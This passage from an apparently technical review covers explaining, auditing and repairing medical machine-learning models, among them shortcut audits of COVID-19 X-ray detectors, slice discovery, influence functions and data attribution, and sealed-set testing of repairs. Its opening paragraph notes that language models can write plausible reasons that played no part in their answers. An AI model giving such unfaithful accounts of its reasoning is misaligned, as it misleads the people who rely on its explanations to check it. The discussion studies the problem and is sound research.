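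Conversely, a language model can write reasons that specialists like even if those reasons played no part in its answer, as the tests with planted hints showed. Havaldar and colleagues suggest training models to produce better-aligned explanations. Unless that training also tests faithfulness, it could merely teach models to write what specialists expect.

### Judging explanations by the decisions they improve

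Orgad and colleagues propose a different standard, actionability. Interpretability work is actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability research. They grade such work on how precisely it specifies the action (concreteness) and on the evidence that the action helps (validation). The claim "This could help doctors" is weak on both. The recommendation "Re-examine the patient when the alarm's explanation cites only age" is concrete, and a trial showing that it prevented unnecessary treatment would validate it.

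By this standard, an unfamiliar reason counts in an explanation's favour if it improves decisions. Some researchers object that nobody can predict which basic findings will be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and do not ask all work to have an immediate use.

Eric Wong co-wrote FIX, T-FIX and the actionability paper, but neither FIX nor T-FIX measures whether a higher score leads to better decisions. Havaldar and colleagues leave that question to future studies.

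In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) put the idea in mathematical form. Let u(a, s) be the value of taking action a when the true state is s, such as ordering a biopsy when the disease is present. The value of an explanation to its users is then

E[ u(a, s) ] with the explanation − E[ u(a, s) ] without it

They prove that this difference is zero for an ideal decision-maker who already has the model's input and prediction, because the explanation is computed from those two things and adds no new information. An explanation can therefore help only people who have not made full use of the input. This suggests an easy preliminary check: measure how much people's decisions could improve if they used all the information in front of them. If the possible improvement is small, no explanation will help much.

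Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments in this way. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations written by experts changed their accuracy by 0.00. Matching expert reasoning was evidently not enough to improve accuracy, but the explanations added little to the information readers had already used, so the result may not apply to sepsis.

In the other experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Heat maps from LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but maps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Much of the benefit may therefore not have come from what the maps showed, so a trial of explanations needs a comparison group that sees meaningless ones. Trials with clinicians, which a later section covers, are also slow and expensive, while the T-FIX experiments cost about $1,500 in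 model usage fees. Alignment scores cannot replace trials, but they are a reasonable way to choose which explanations to test.

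## Finding shortcuts and groups of cases where a model fails

Explanations might help people decide whether to use a model at all. In 2020, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks and examined what they had learned.

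### An audit of COVID-19 detectors

In the published work, the X-rays with COVID-19 came from one source and those without it from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this arrangement by taking positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays, most of them cropped from scientific publications, and negative images from the NIH's collection of 112,120.

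The networks did well on held-out images from the same two sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. So did networks trained on the Spanish X-rays and tested on the first collection, even though all the Spanish images came from one region.

Heat maps pointed to a possible cause. They often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, the corners of the image, and the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19. Heat maps alone would be weak evidence, so DeGrave and colleagues also edited the images. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the predicted odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped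 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps had a larger effect than the marker swap on the negative image, and none did on the positive one.

Even the score at the new hospitals may have overstated how well the networks detected disease. Networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at many hospitals, so a shortcut based on either could still raise the score in an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the external score came from shortcuts.

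According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the audit covered hundreds of models. The original papers usually gave instructions for training a model instead of the model itself, and the same instructions can produce different models. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported that DeGrave thought such models were rarely or never used in clinical practice.

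A check that takes less work examines the data before a model is trained. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks, called detectives, that each test for one suspect property, such as the sharpness of the image. If a detective can tell positive from negative images, a diagnostic model could use the same property. The detectives found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging, but the method can only rule out shortcuts in properties for which somebody has built a detective.

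### Hospital signatures in foundation models

A foundation model is a large network that developers pretrain on broad data and others adapt to particular tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested whether pretraining on many images makes differences between hospitals unimportant. It examined ten models for images of tissue samples, which vary with each hospital's stains and scanners.

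The test's robustness index is above 1 if images that a model represents as similar share their biology, such as the type of cancer, more often than they share a hospital. Only one of the ten models scored above 1, and only slightly. The models' representations also predicted the hospital more accurately than the cancer type. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) tested 20 models with a related measure that scores each image separately. Every model had some images for which the hospital or a similar confounder mattered more than the biology, though the number of these images varied widely between models.

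*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out that a model can contain information about the hospital without its diagnoses depending on that information. The paper cites an experiment that removed much of this information from UNI, a pathology model. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The 2025 study has better evidence that the information does harm. When classifiers built on the ten models got a cancer type wrong, the errors could be traced to images of other cancer types from the same hospital.

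### Can explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

DeGrave and colleagues had a reason to suspect the sources before they looked at any heat map. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations would help someone with no such suspicion. They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays labelled by age group, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The shortcut was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background, and in training it appeared only on images of one class, such as the pre-puberty class for the hand X-rays.

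To confirm that a model relied on the planted signal, they took images without the signal that the model had not assigned to the chosen class j, and then added the signal:

spurious score = P( model predicts j with the signal | model did not predict j without it )

They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. The spurious models in the experiment therefore rely on a shortcut almost completely. Partial reliance would probably be harder to detect.

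Three measures then compare explanations:

- **Known signal:** Does the spurious model's explanation of an image with the signal match an ideal explanation that marks only the signal? A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern:** How similar are the two models' explanations of an image without the signal? A high score is bad, because the spurious model's explanation then gives no warning.
- **False alarm:** How similar are the two models' explanations of an image with the signal? A high score is bad, because a normal model then looks spurious.

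The scores for heat maps measure visual similarity. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table shows the results for hand X-rays, and its "three methods" columns give the range across the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

| Measure | Tag, three methods | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, three methods | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
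|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

Researchers could use heat maps to confirm that a model relied on a visible tag, but they could not detect reliance on a blur, even when they knew about it. The maps also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that a model relies on it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal models matched the ideal map of the tag slightly better (0.76) than those of spurious models (0.71), which relied on the tag.

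The scores for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps of clean images do not reveal the tag. But for three of the four methods, the two models' maps were only weakly similar. A user with only one model would be unlikely to notice the difference.

TCAV, which tests for concepts that the user names, detected the tag and the stripes when users named them, and gave fewer false alarms than heat maps. It too missed the blur. When users tested only anatomical concepts such as the wrist, the scores were similar for normal models and models that relied on a shortcut. Rankings of influential training examples, which the next section explains, exposed a shortcut only if the user started from an image that contained it.

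### The study of 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
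|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed people using TCAV rejected the spurious model. Among uninformed people, all three kinds of explanation lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3, so explanations made them more hesitant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw training examples were just as hesitant about the normal model. Informed people with no explanation rated the spurious model above the normal one, so one-point differences are weak evidence. The study also provides little evidence about radiologists, who might recognise a suspicious pattern in an X-ray without a hint.

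Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more evidence of shortcuts than people can see. For each of three planted signals, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model relied on the signal, and tested it on explanations from 60 unseen models, where guessing would be right half the time.

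On one set of simple shapes, the classifier was right for 72 to 83 percent of heat maps and 80 to 89 percent of lists of influential training examples. On another set, it was right for at least 98 percent of heat maps. It did about as well on this second set when the images lacked the signal and belonged to a class unconnected with it, where a person would see nothing wrong.

This only partially answers Adebayo and colleagues. The classifier learned from explanations of models with the same planted signal, so the signal was unknown only in that nobody had described it to the classifier. A hospital that could build 100 models with a particular shortcut would already know what to look for. The result still shows that heat maps can differ in ways people miss, and it may help researchers design better tools.

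Software can also suggest what to test. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to a network for chest X-rays and kept the 120 internal features that best separated images with a collapsed lung from the rest. A language model then rated how spurious each feature seemed, without access to labels for chest drains. The researchers asked it to look for tubes and drains in one version and for any cue that is not itself evidence of the disease in another, which is closer to searching for an unknown shortcut.

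### How slice discovery works

Another approach starts from the model's mistakes. An error slice is a coherent group of cases on which a model does markedly worse than on average, such as X-rays taken from the side. Slice discovery searches for these groups in three steps:

1. **Embed the cases.** A pretrained network converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases get similar lists.
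2. **Cluster them by content and error.** An algorithm looks for groups of similar cases that the model gets wrong in the same way.
3. **Describe each cluster in words.** Software looks for words that fit the cluster better than they fit other cases.

Many later methods build on Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022. It uses a network trained on both images and text, so it can search for phrases whose embeddings lie close to a cluster of images. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, adapted it to medical data. Their version chooses clusters by maximising

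Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(uᵢ | Sⱼ) · [ P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ) ]^γ

Here uᵢ is the embedding of case i, yᵢ its true label, ŷᵢ the model's prediction and Sⱼ the j-th slice. The term with uᵢ favours slices whose cases have similar content. The terms in brackets favour slices whose cases share a label and a prediction, for instance sick patients whom the model classified as healthy. A larger γ puts more weight on errors, and Liu and colleagues set it to 10.

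They tested the method on chest X-rays by training classifiers to have known weaknesses. One learned to associate medical devices with the absence of a collapsed lung. Another was trained on very few side views of enlarged hearts, and a third on partly wrong labels. The usual score, Precision@10, is how many of the ten cases that best fit a slice belong to the planted weak group.

| Information in the embedding | Devices | Rare side view | Wrong labels |
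|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Metadata alone | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| No slicing (all errors pooled) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Slicing helped a great deal with the rare side view and a little with devices. With wrong labels, only three of the seven combinations that Liu and colleagues tried beat the pooled errors. Adding more information did not reliably help. Metadata alone did best on the side view because the metadata include the view, so an auditor could have found that weakness with a simple table of error rates. The scores also somewhat overstate what an auditor would achieve, because for each run Liu and colleagues reported whichever of up to five slices best matched the planted group, and an auditor would not know that group in advance.

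The descriptions were more useful than these scores suggest. For each slice, the method lists words that appear more often in the reports or metadata of misclassified cases than of correctly classified cases with the same label. It listed "tube" and "line" for the first classifier and "lateral" for the second. For the third, it listed "portable", although the planted group was frontal views. A radiologist could connect the two, because portable machines take frontal X-rays, but a developer might have dismissed the word as noise.

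### Slices based on concepts

Domino's descriptions come from a separate network, so they may not match the reason the model failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) addresses this by working with concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then a label. The method finds the concepts whose values most affect the wrong predictions, clusters the misclassified cases by their scores on those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine membership in it.

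On four benchmarks with known weak groups, CB-SLICE had a Precision@10 of 0.83 to 1.00 when the two halves of the model were trained together. Domino scored 0.41 to 0.86 on the same models. None of the benchmarks was medical, and in all four the list of concepts included the cause of the failure, such as the background behind a bird. A hospital could not expect similar scores if its list omitted the cause, such as chest drains.

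CB-SLICE can also separate two kinds of failure. Sometimes the network misidentifies the concepts in an image. Other times it gets the concepts right but the label wrong, probably because it has seen too few examples of that combination. In one slice, the model classified land birds photographed over water as water birds. It had also wrongly predicted that these birds were medium-sized, and about 94 percent of medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. The background alone doesn't seem to explain the errors, since the model classified about 80 percent of land birds over water correctly.

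People can also help to define a slice. In Zhang, Wald and colleagues' *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), an algorithm chooses which cases to show a person, who confirms whether each belongs to the slice. On comments labelled for toxicity, it needed 2 to 10 percent of the available answers to reach competitive accuracy on several slices. That could save a specialist's time, but people had defined those slices beforehand, so the experiment tested how few answers software needs to learn to recognise a known group.

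### Counterfactual images

An auditor who suspects a shortcut can test it by changing one thing in an image and running the model again. DeGrave and colleagues did this by hand when they swapped side markers. They also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the haziness of the lungs, as real disease would, but also added and removed markers and altered the edges of the images. The classifiers' predictions usually changed to match. A radiologist can compare the two versions and judge which changes are medically relevant, which is easier than interpreting a heat map.

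Newer tools take instructions in words. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that adds a named condition to a real chest X-ray and is designed to leave the rest of the patient's anatomy unchanged. Two radiology readers, one of them still in training, reviewed 800 edited images between them. They judged 93 percent realistic, and for six of the eight conditions tested, the requested finding was present in 89 to 99 percent of cases. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, so the realism figure may be too high.

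Cooke and colleagues then added one condition at a time to normal X-rays and checked whether models raised their scores for other conditions. All four models did, including two foundation models. In one of the foundation models, Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the score for every other condition by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers infer that the models treat any sign of illness as evidence for every illness.

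That may be right, but the edits can't prove it because they often changed more than the intended condition. RoentMod also enlarged the heart in 35 to 50 percent of images for most conditions and in 92 percent for fluid in the lungs. A model that reported an enlarged heart in those images would be correct. Both foundation models also tended to report fluid in the lungs whichever condition the tool had added, which could be a shortcut or a reaction to traces of the editing. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that edits may leave changes invisible to human readers. Running the tool without adding any disease would help separate these explanations.

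### Why a search produces false alarms

An auditor who examines enough groups will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a model has no weak group, and the auditor tests 100 slices for an unusually high error rate at the 5 percent significance level. About five slices will fail. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

A small slice can have a high error rate just by chance. If a model is wrong 10 percent of the time on every kind of patient, about 4 percent of slices of 20 patients will contain five or more errors, an error rate of at least 25 percent.

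The standard correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005. A slice of 20 patients then needs at least eight errors to count as significant. This prevents most false alarms but also misses real problems. If the model's true error rate on a slice were 25 percent, the slice would reach eight errors only about one time in ten.

Slice discovery makes the problem worse because the algorithm uses the model's errors to form the groups. CB-SLICE clusters only misclassified cases, so every slice has an error rate of 100 percent. Konforti and colleagues accept that some slices reflect noise, and rank slices by how similar their members are and how consistently the model mislabels them. The ranking helps to decide which slices to examine first, but it does not measure how often the model fails on similar cases.

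Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a statistical check in *GH-ESD*. A language model generates conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground, and a second model scores how well each case fits the condition. GH-ESD keeps a condition only if errors become more common as the fit improves. On an object detection benchmark, its Precision@10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative. The check is sensible, but it looks for the steepest trend across many overlapping windows of cases, some of which may contain only five. That trend may be steep by chance, so the check can still raise false alarms.

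A simpler safeguard is to search one set of cases and test the resulting description on another. If a model seems to fail on portable X-rays in the first set, the auditor can collect 200 new ones. A model with a 10 percent error rate on such X-rays would make about 20 errors, and seldom more than 29, while one with a 25 percent error rate would make about 50. The auditor also has far fewer hypotheses to correct for, because only the most promising slices are tested on new cases.

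### What no search can find

These methods can find a failure only if the evaluation data contain it. If every patient with a collapsed lung in the data already has a chest drain, no slice will show that the model misses the condition in patients without one. Counterfactual images can fill some gaps, but the generator is also limited by its training data. RoentMod's training data came from a single institution in Boston, so its images may not accurately show how a disease looks on another hospital's equipment.

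Searching for errors also misses some faults because they produce correct answers on the available data. It would have missed the asthma rule in the pneumonia model, for example, because the rule held for the patients in the records.

Rare groups fall in between. If a model makes no errors on n patients from a group, its true error rate on that group could still, with 95 percent confidence, be as high as

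1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is about 10 percent for 30 patients, about 1 percent for 300, and 100 percent for a group with no patients in the data.

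## Tracing errors to training data and testing repairs

Suppose a search shows that a bone-age model overestimates the ages of young children. One possible cause is a wrong label among the training scans. The surest way to check a suspect scan is to delete it, retrain the model and see whether the error shrinks. Checking 100,000 scans one at a time would take 100,000 training runs, so researchers use data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given prediction.

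### The influence function

The influence function comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. If training minimises the average loss over n examples, deleting example z changes the loss on a test case by approximately

(1/n) · ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each ∇L is the gradient of the loss on that case with respect to the model's parameters, not its input features. H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average training loss and measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. A negative result means that deleting z would lower the test loss, so z was harmful.

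For example, a very small model predicts a child's age as θ times a maturity score read from a scan, with a loss of ½(prediction − label)². In the four training scans, the correct age is always three times the score, but someone typed 19 instead of 9 for the third scan. Training therefore gives θ = 4 instead of 3. For a new six-year-old with a score of 2, the model predicts 8, a loss of 2.

| Scan | Score | Label | Estimated change in loss if deleted | Actual change after retraining |
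|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | +0.13 | +0.14 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | +0.53 | +0.66 |
| 3 | 3 | 19 | −2.80 | −2.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | +2.13 | +7.18 |

The gradient for a scan with score x and label y is (4x − y)x, which is −21 for the third scan and 4 for the new child. The curvature times n is the sum of the squared scores, which is 30. The estimate for the third scan is therefore 4 × (−21) / 30 = −2.8. A radiologist would check that scan first because its estimate is the only negative one in the column. Correcting its label to 9 brings θ back to 3 and the prediction to 6.

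The estimated sizes are inaccurate, since a loss of 2 cannot fall by 2.8. The formula assumes a small change, but each scan here is a quarter of the data. It still ranks the scans correctly, and researchers usually judge these methods by rank correlation.

Koh and Liang tried the method on a logistic regression that predicted which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was not obvious from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a child. But when they computed influence scores for one misclassified child, the four training children clearly stood out, each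 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

### Why the estimates fail for deep networks

The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is generally true of deep networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared the formula's estimates with the results of retraining on a small dataset of flower measurements. The rank correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

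Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the gap between influence estimates and the results of retraining to three mismatches. First, retraining from scratch can reach a different solution, while the formula describes a small move away from the current one. Second, practical versions of the formula include a damping term that keeps the model near its current state. Third, training usually stops early, so part of the change seen after retraining comes from the extra training. Influence estimates did closely match the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's other predictions roughly the same.

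On this account, influence functions are better suited to finding suspicious labels than to predicting what a repair will do. But the different end points cannot be the whole explanation, because Basu and colleagues still found low correlations when they restarted their flower networks from the trained weights.

### Datamodels, TRAK and MAGIC

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, replaced the formula with brute force. They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. For each test photograph, they then fitted

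predicted output = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ · (1 if example i was in the training half, otherwise 0)

The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of example i. On new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the models' average outputs. The scores also show how fragile predictions can be. For half of the test photographs, deleting fewer than 200 well-chosen training photographs or mislabelling 35 was enough to make the models wrong. Random labelling mistakes would do much less harm, because those 35 were chosen to do the most damage to one prediction.

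*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) achieved similar accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. It treats the trained network as a logistic regression whose input features are each example's gradients. It compresses the gradients by random projection, applies a version of the influence formula, and averages the results over a handful of models. The paper also defined the usual test for such methods, the linear datamodeling score, which is computed by retraining on many random subsets of the data and taking the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

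*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes all the randomness in training, then works backwards through every training step to compute the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to each example's weight. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements and proposed SPELL, a version that needs less compute when handling many predictions at once. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on small language models learning arithmetic from scratch.

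| Method and setting | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| Earlier methods, CIFAR-10, 1% of data removed | 0.25 |
| MAGIC, CIFAR-10, 1% removed (two studies) | 0.96 and 0.91 |
| MAGIC, CIFAR-10, 5% removed | 0.78 |
| MAGIC, fine-tuning a small language model, 1% or 5% removed | above 0.99 |
| SPELL, CIFAR-10, 1% removed, 100 backward passes for 500 predictions | 0.45 |
| MAGIC, training a small language model from scratch | 0.17–0.22 |
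| MAGIC, 100-step stretches of such training | 0.86–0.99 |

The jump from 0.25 to 0.96 is partly because the two methods predict different things. TRAK predicts how models trained on different data would behave on average, while MAGIC predicts how one particular model would have turned out. A hospital investigating one puzzling error would usually want the second kind of prediction. Computing it would also be feasible, since a backward pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. But every further prediction needs its own pass, and the version that uses less computation loses much of the accuracy.

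Long training runs are harder to attribute. In the run that Lee and colleagues attributed in full, the derivatives grew by about 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step, and after 30,518 steps 45 percent of the scores had overflowed. Limiting the derivatives' growth kept the scores finite, but they barely predicted anything. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) also identifies training length and learning rate as main sources of error in related methods.

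The rankings also apply only to a single training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of examples had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. A hospital that deletes the scans MAGIC attributes an error to and then retrains from a new random start therefore cannot rely on MAGIC's forecast. A labeling error that a radiologist has confirmed, however, does not depend on the training run.

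### Wrong labels in test sets

Wrong labels in a test set can make a good model look bad or a bad model look good. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used test sets for such errors with a method called confident learning. It flags an image labelled "cat" if a model's predicted probability of "dog" is at least as high as its average for images labelled "dog". Crowdworkers confirmed that about half of the flagged labels they reviewed were wrong. The estimated error rate averaged just over 3 percent across the ten sets and was about 6 percent for ImageNet.

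Correcting the labels mattered most for comparisons between models. On the mislabelled images, smaller networks often did better than larger ones once the labels were corrected, perhaps because the larger networks had learned to reproduce the labellers' habitual mistakes. ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet if such images were about 6 percent more common. Crowdworkers cannot check chest X-rays, so a similar audit in medicine would need specialists, who might spend half their time on false alarms.

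Ilyas and colleagues used high datamodel scores to find test images with near-copies in the training data. These near-copies make the test too easy.

### How repairs damage other cases

The simplest repair is to correct, delete or reweight the training data. Koh and Liang flipped 10 percent of the labels in a set of emails marked as spam or not spam, then checked the emails in order of how much each one influenced the model's loss on that same email. This restored the data with fewer checks than going in random order or by training loss. Orgad and colleagues cite a robotics study that used influence functions to discard harmful demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with 33 percent of the original data.

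Deleting influential examples is riskier when their labels are correct. In the readmission case, all four children's records were accurate, and the error came from the 20 missing ones. Deleting the records of the three children who had returned would have removed most of the little data the model had on children. Lee and colleagues found a similar danger on a larger scale. Worked arithmetic examples were heavily overrepresented in both the most harmful 5 percent and the most helpful 5 percent of the training data. When they deleted all of these examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size.

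Another option is to retrain only the network's last layer, which is usually a linear formula applied to a few thousand internal features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) did this using a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer worked. On photographs of land and water birds, accuracy on the worst group, such as water birds photographed over land, rose from about 75 to 93 percent. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from about 98 to 94 percent, because the background had helped the model classify the common cases.

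Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, made the last layer small enough for a person to inspect. They refitted its weights W by minimising

prediction loss + λ [ (1 − α)/2 · ‖W‖² + α · ‖W‖₁ ]

The ‖W‖₁ term, the sum of the weights' absolute values, sets most of the weights to exactly zero. On ImageNet, keeping a few dozen of the 2,048 features per class preserved most of the accuracy. An expert can look at the images that activate each remaining feature and, if a feature responds to a hospital tag, delete its weight. The method can also expose side effects of earlier repairs. One language model for detecting toxic comments had been retrained to reduce its bias against identity groups. Its sparse layer showed that it now treated mentions of Christianity as a sign that a comment was harmless.

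In a concept bottleneck, correcting a concept changes one patient's prediction, whereas editing a weight affects every patient. Suppose a model reports a collapsed lung when this score is positive:

2 × (visible air gap) + 3 × (chest drain) − 2.5

A patient with a clear gap of 1 and no drain scores −0.5, so the model misses the condition. An expert deletes the drain term and changes the constant to −1.5. That patient now scores 0.5 and is classified correctly. But a patient with a drain and a faint gap of 0.5 drops from 1.5 to −0.5, so the model now misses a case it used to catch. The change may still be worthwhile, since staff already know that the patient with the drain has the condition. Accuracy alone is not enough to decide whether it is, because it counts both patients equally.

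### EvalRx: testing a repair on sealed cases

Anyone proposing a repair should therefore show what it fixes and what it breaks on cases that played no part in designing it. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EvalRx*, describe a protocol in which AI agents diagnose and repair another model:

1. The system splits the labelled cases into an exploration set and a sealed set.
2. On the exploration set, it measures many signals, such as whether an answer changes when the question is reworded, and tests which of them accompany errors.
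3. It writes one to three hypotheses and freezes them. Each specifies the cases it covers, the direction and minimum size of the expected effect, and the test that could refute it.
4. It runs those tests and marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or inconclusive.
5. It looks for a repair, starting with changes to the prompt and moving on to extra processing steps, changes to internal computations and, with human approval, retraining. It freezes the best candidate and compares it with the unchanged model on the sealed cases.

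To correct for multiple tests, EvalRx uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure or a variant of it. Given m p-values in increasing order, the procedure finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 · k/m

and accepts the first k results. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5 percent of the accepted results are false. This misses fewer real effects than dividing the significance level by m, but lets more false ones through.

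In the final comparison, both versions of the model answer the same questions, so the change in accuracy is the number of answers fixed minus the number broken, divided by the number of questions. Liu and colleagues give three examples.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Cases fixed | Cases broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts | 49.2% | 79.7% | 45 | 6 |
| Sorting words | 12.0% | 25.6% | 22 | 5 |
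| Questions about audio | 43.0% | 60.2% | 30 | 8 |

A repair can produce a net gain and still break a large share of the cases the model used to get right. The word-sorting figures imply about 125 test cases, of which the original model got 15 right. The repair broke five of those, or a third.

Liu and colleagues tested four model families on text, images and audio. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations, by 1.4 to 10.9 percentage points and by 5.8 on average. It rose in 30 of 36 cases when measured by individual task. These are good results, though the models were mostly small and none of the tasks was medical. The averages also slightly overstate the benefit of the repairs, because EvalRx keeps the original model when a repair fails on the sealed cases, so a harmful repair counts as no change rather than a loss.

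The evidence is weaker for the diagnoses than for the repairs because, by default, step 4 tests the hypotheses on the same exploration cases that suggested them. Freezing a hypothesis stops anyone from adjusting it after the test, but it does not remove chance patterns in those cases, so a "supported" diagnosis may not hold for new cases.

Liu and colleagues chose this default because each group of failures contained few cases, and in pilot runs few hypotheses were supported when tested on separate cases. They attribute this to the small samples, but some of the hypotheses may also have been false, which a separate test is supposed to reveal.

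The sealed comparison does not depend on the diagnosis. In the audio example, the system found no supported explanation for the errors, yet the repair raised accuracy by 17 points. Liu and colleagues have not yet compared EvalRx with a direct search for repairs using the same amount of compute, so it is unclear how much the diagnoses contribute to the gains.

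## Proving limits on how predictions and explanations can change

A repaired model can pass a test on sealed cases and still fail badly on almost identical inputs. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an image network that classified a photograph as a sloth with more than 99 percent confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 in each pixel, too small for a person to notice, the network classified the photograph as a race car with the same confidence.

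Researchers find such inputs with attacks, algorithms that search for the most damaging change. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Kohli and colleagues report that many models seemed robust under weak attacks but had essentially zero accuracy under stronger ones. A certificate, by contrast, proves that no attack of a given kind can succeed.

### Pushing bounds through a small network

The property that researchers have studied most is that no small perturbation changes the label. For an input x and a perturbation size ε, it reads

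f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for all features j

No program can try every x′, because there are infinitely many. The simplest alternative, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each number in the network, layer by layer.

Suppose a very small network receives the brightness of two patches of an X-ray, x₁ and x₂, and reports a fracture if its output m is positive:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

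h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

m = h₁ − h₂ − 1

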